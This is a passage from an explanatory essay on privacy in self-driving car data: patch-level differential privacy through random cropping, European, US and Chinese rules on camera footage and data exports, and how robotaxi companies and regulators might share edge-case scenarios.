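It may be possible to protect only the private part of an image. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2026) defines two datasets as neighbours if they differ only in one rectangular patch of one image, such as a number plate. Networks often train on random crops, and a crop that leaves out the plate reveals nothing about it. If an image is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and each crop is 512 by 512, a plate 40 pixels wide in the middle appears at least partly in about 36% of the crops. Because some crops miss the plate, developers can add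 less noise for the same privacy guarantee. The method gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy on two driving datasets.

However, the guarantee applies to any patch of the chosen size, so it also hides a small piece of debris that appears in a single image. It is weaker for a person who appears in hundreds of frames of a clip.

Differential privacy would not have prevented any of the documented harms, because Tesla's staff shared the actual recordings and GM sold the data directly. A driving company could reasonably train its perception software without differential privacy if it controlled who could watch the clips, deleted what it didn't need and didn't release the trained model publicly.

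### The law in Europe, the United States and China

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | State privacy laws and FTC action against unfair or deceptive practices | Personal information law and 2021 rules on car data |
| People outside the car | A company needs a legal basis, such as its legitimate interests | Rights to see and delete data in some states | A company must remove or blur faces if footage leaves the car without consent |
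| Sending data abroad | Only with approved safeguards | Limits on bulk sensitive data going to China and a few other countries | Outside video with faces or plates needs a security assessment first |

Waymo relies on its legitimate interests when it uses camera recordings in Europe to make maps and to test and improve its cars. It doesn't need each pedestrian's consent, but it must weigh its interests against theirs. The experiments on blurring are relevant to this test because a company will find it harder to justify keeping clear faces for training if a detector learns just as well from blurred ones. In Britain, Waymo can skip the balancing test when it needs the data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime.

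Waymo can send European data to the US under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which covers certified companies, or under standard contracts. Europe's top court struck down two earlier agreements like the Framework, in 2015 and 2020, so a company that pools all its recordings in California is taking a legal risk.

The US has no general federal privacy law. Residents of California, Texas, Virginia and some other states can ask a company to show or delete their data. Elsewhere, people depend mostly on the FTC, which usually acts after harm has occurred, as it did with GM. American limits on data exports are mainly meant to protect national security. Since 2025, the Justice Department has restricted the transfer of bulk location and biometric data to China and several other countries. Commerce Department rules also ban Chinese-linked driving software from new cars, starting with the 2027 model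 year.

China has the most specific rules about recording people on the street. *Requirements of data security for intelligent and connected vehicles* (2026), a draft standard from an association in Hubei province (湖北省智能网联汽车与智慧城市基础设施协同发展促进会), includes test methods for anonymisation and its false detections. But the state has wide access to data, and the rules on data exports also serve to stop detailed images of sensitive places from leaving the country. WeRide stores riders' data in China and says it may share the data if the authorities require it.

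Baidu says in its *Declaration of Data Open and Sharing* that data collected in China may be stored only on servers there. A carmaker that sells in all three markets may therefore have to keep separate archives. A hazard could then appear too rarely in each archive to learn from, even if the carmaker has recorded it several times worldwide. The carmaker could still send a written description or a simulated version of the hazard abroad more easily than the original video.

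### Sharing edge cases between companies and with regulators

If one company's car drives into a closed lane, its competitors could check their own software before the same thing happens to them. They can often do this without the recording, because a description of where the cones stood, how fast the car was going and what it did is enough to build a simulation. Such a description identifies nobody, so privacy can't be the reason when companies refuse to share it. Researchers at the University of Warwick helped to set up a shared database of such scenarios in 2021.

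Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a competitor could benefit from millions of miles of testing without paying for them. A detailed list of weaknesses could also help an attacker. In 2022 Waymo successfully sued to stop California's Department of Motor Vehicles from releasing parts of the company's permit application, including how its cars handle certain emergencies. Tesla has redacted its accounts of crashes. When Senator Markey asked seven companies how often remote assistants change what a car does, all of them withheld the figure.

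All of that information can be shared without revealing anyone's face or address, so trade secrecy obstructs safety here much more than privacy does. The number of times Waymo's cars have met a stopped school bus also contains no personal data. It would help regulators more than thousands of hours of video, because they could use it to calculate the rate of violations per encounter.

Business secrecy can also work against privacy. WeRide may refuse a person's request for their own data if it involves business secrets. On those grounds, it could refuse to tell someone what a robotaxi had recorded about them, or to tell an injured person why the robotaxi hit them.

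Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and other staff, removed the names and published the lessons. Airlines also pool flight data through a Federal Aviation Administration programme. They compete on price and service but share an interest in safety, because a crash at one airline frightens passengers of all of them. Robotaxi companies have much the same interest, though they compete more directly on how well their software drives.

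A sharing scheme also has to reward useful data. Baidu credits partners on its data platform by the number of kilometres they provide, so a partner gets more credit for a thousand kilometres of empty motorway than for one clip of an officer directing traffic at a broken signal. Giving credit for situations that make other companies' software fail would encourage partners to share those situations and give them less reason to hand over the rest of their data.

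Descriptions are less useful when the problem is detection. If a car fails to detect a worker in an unusual yellow suit, other companies need images of the suit to test whether their own software has the same fault. The worker's face can be blurred in nearly all of these images.
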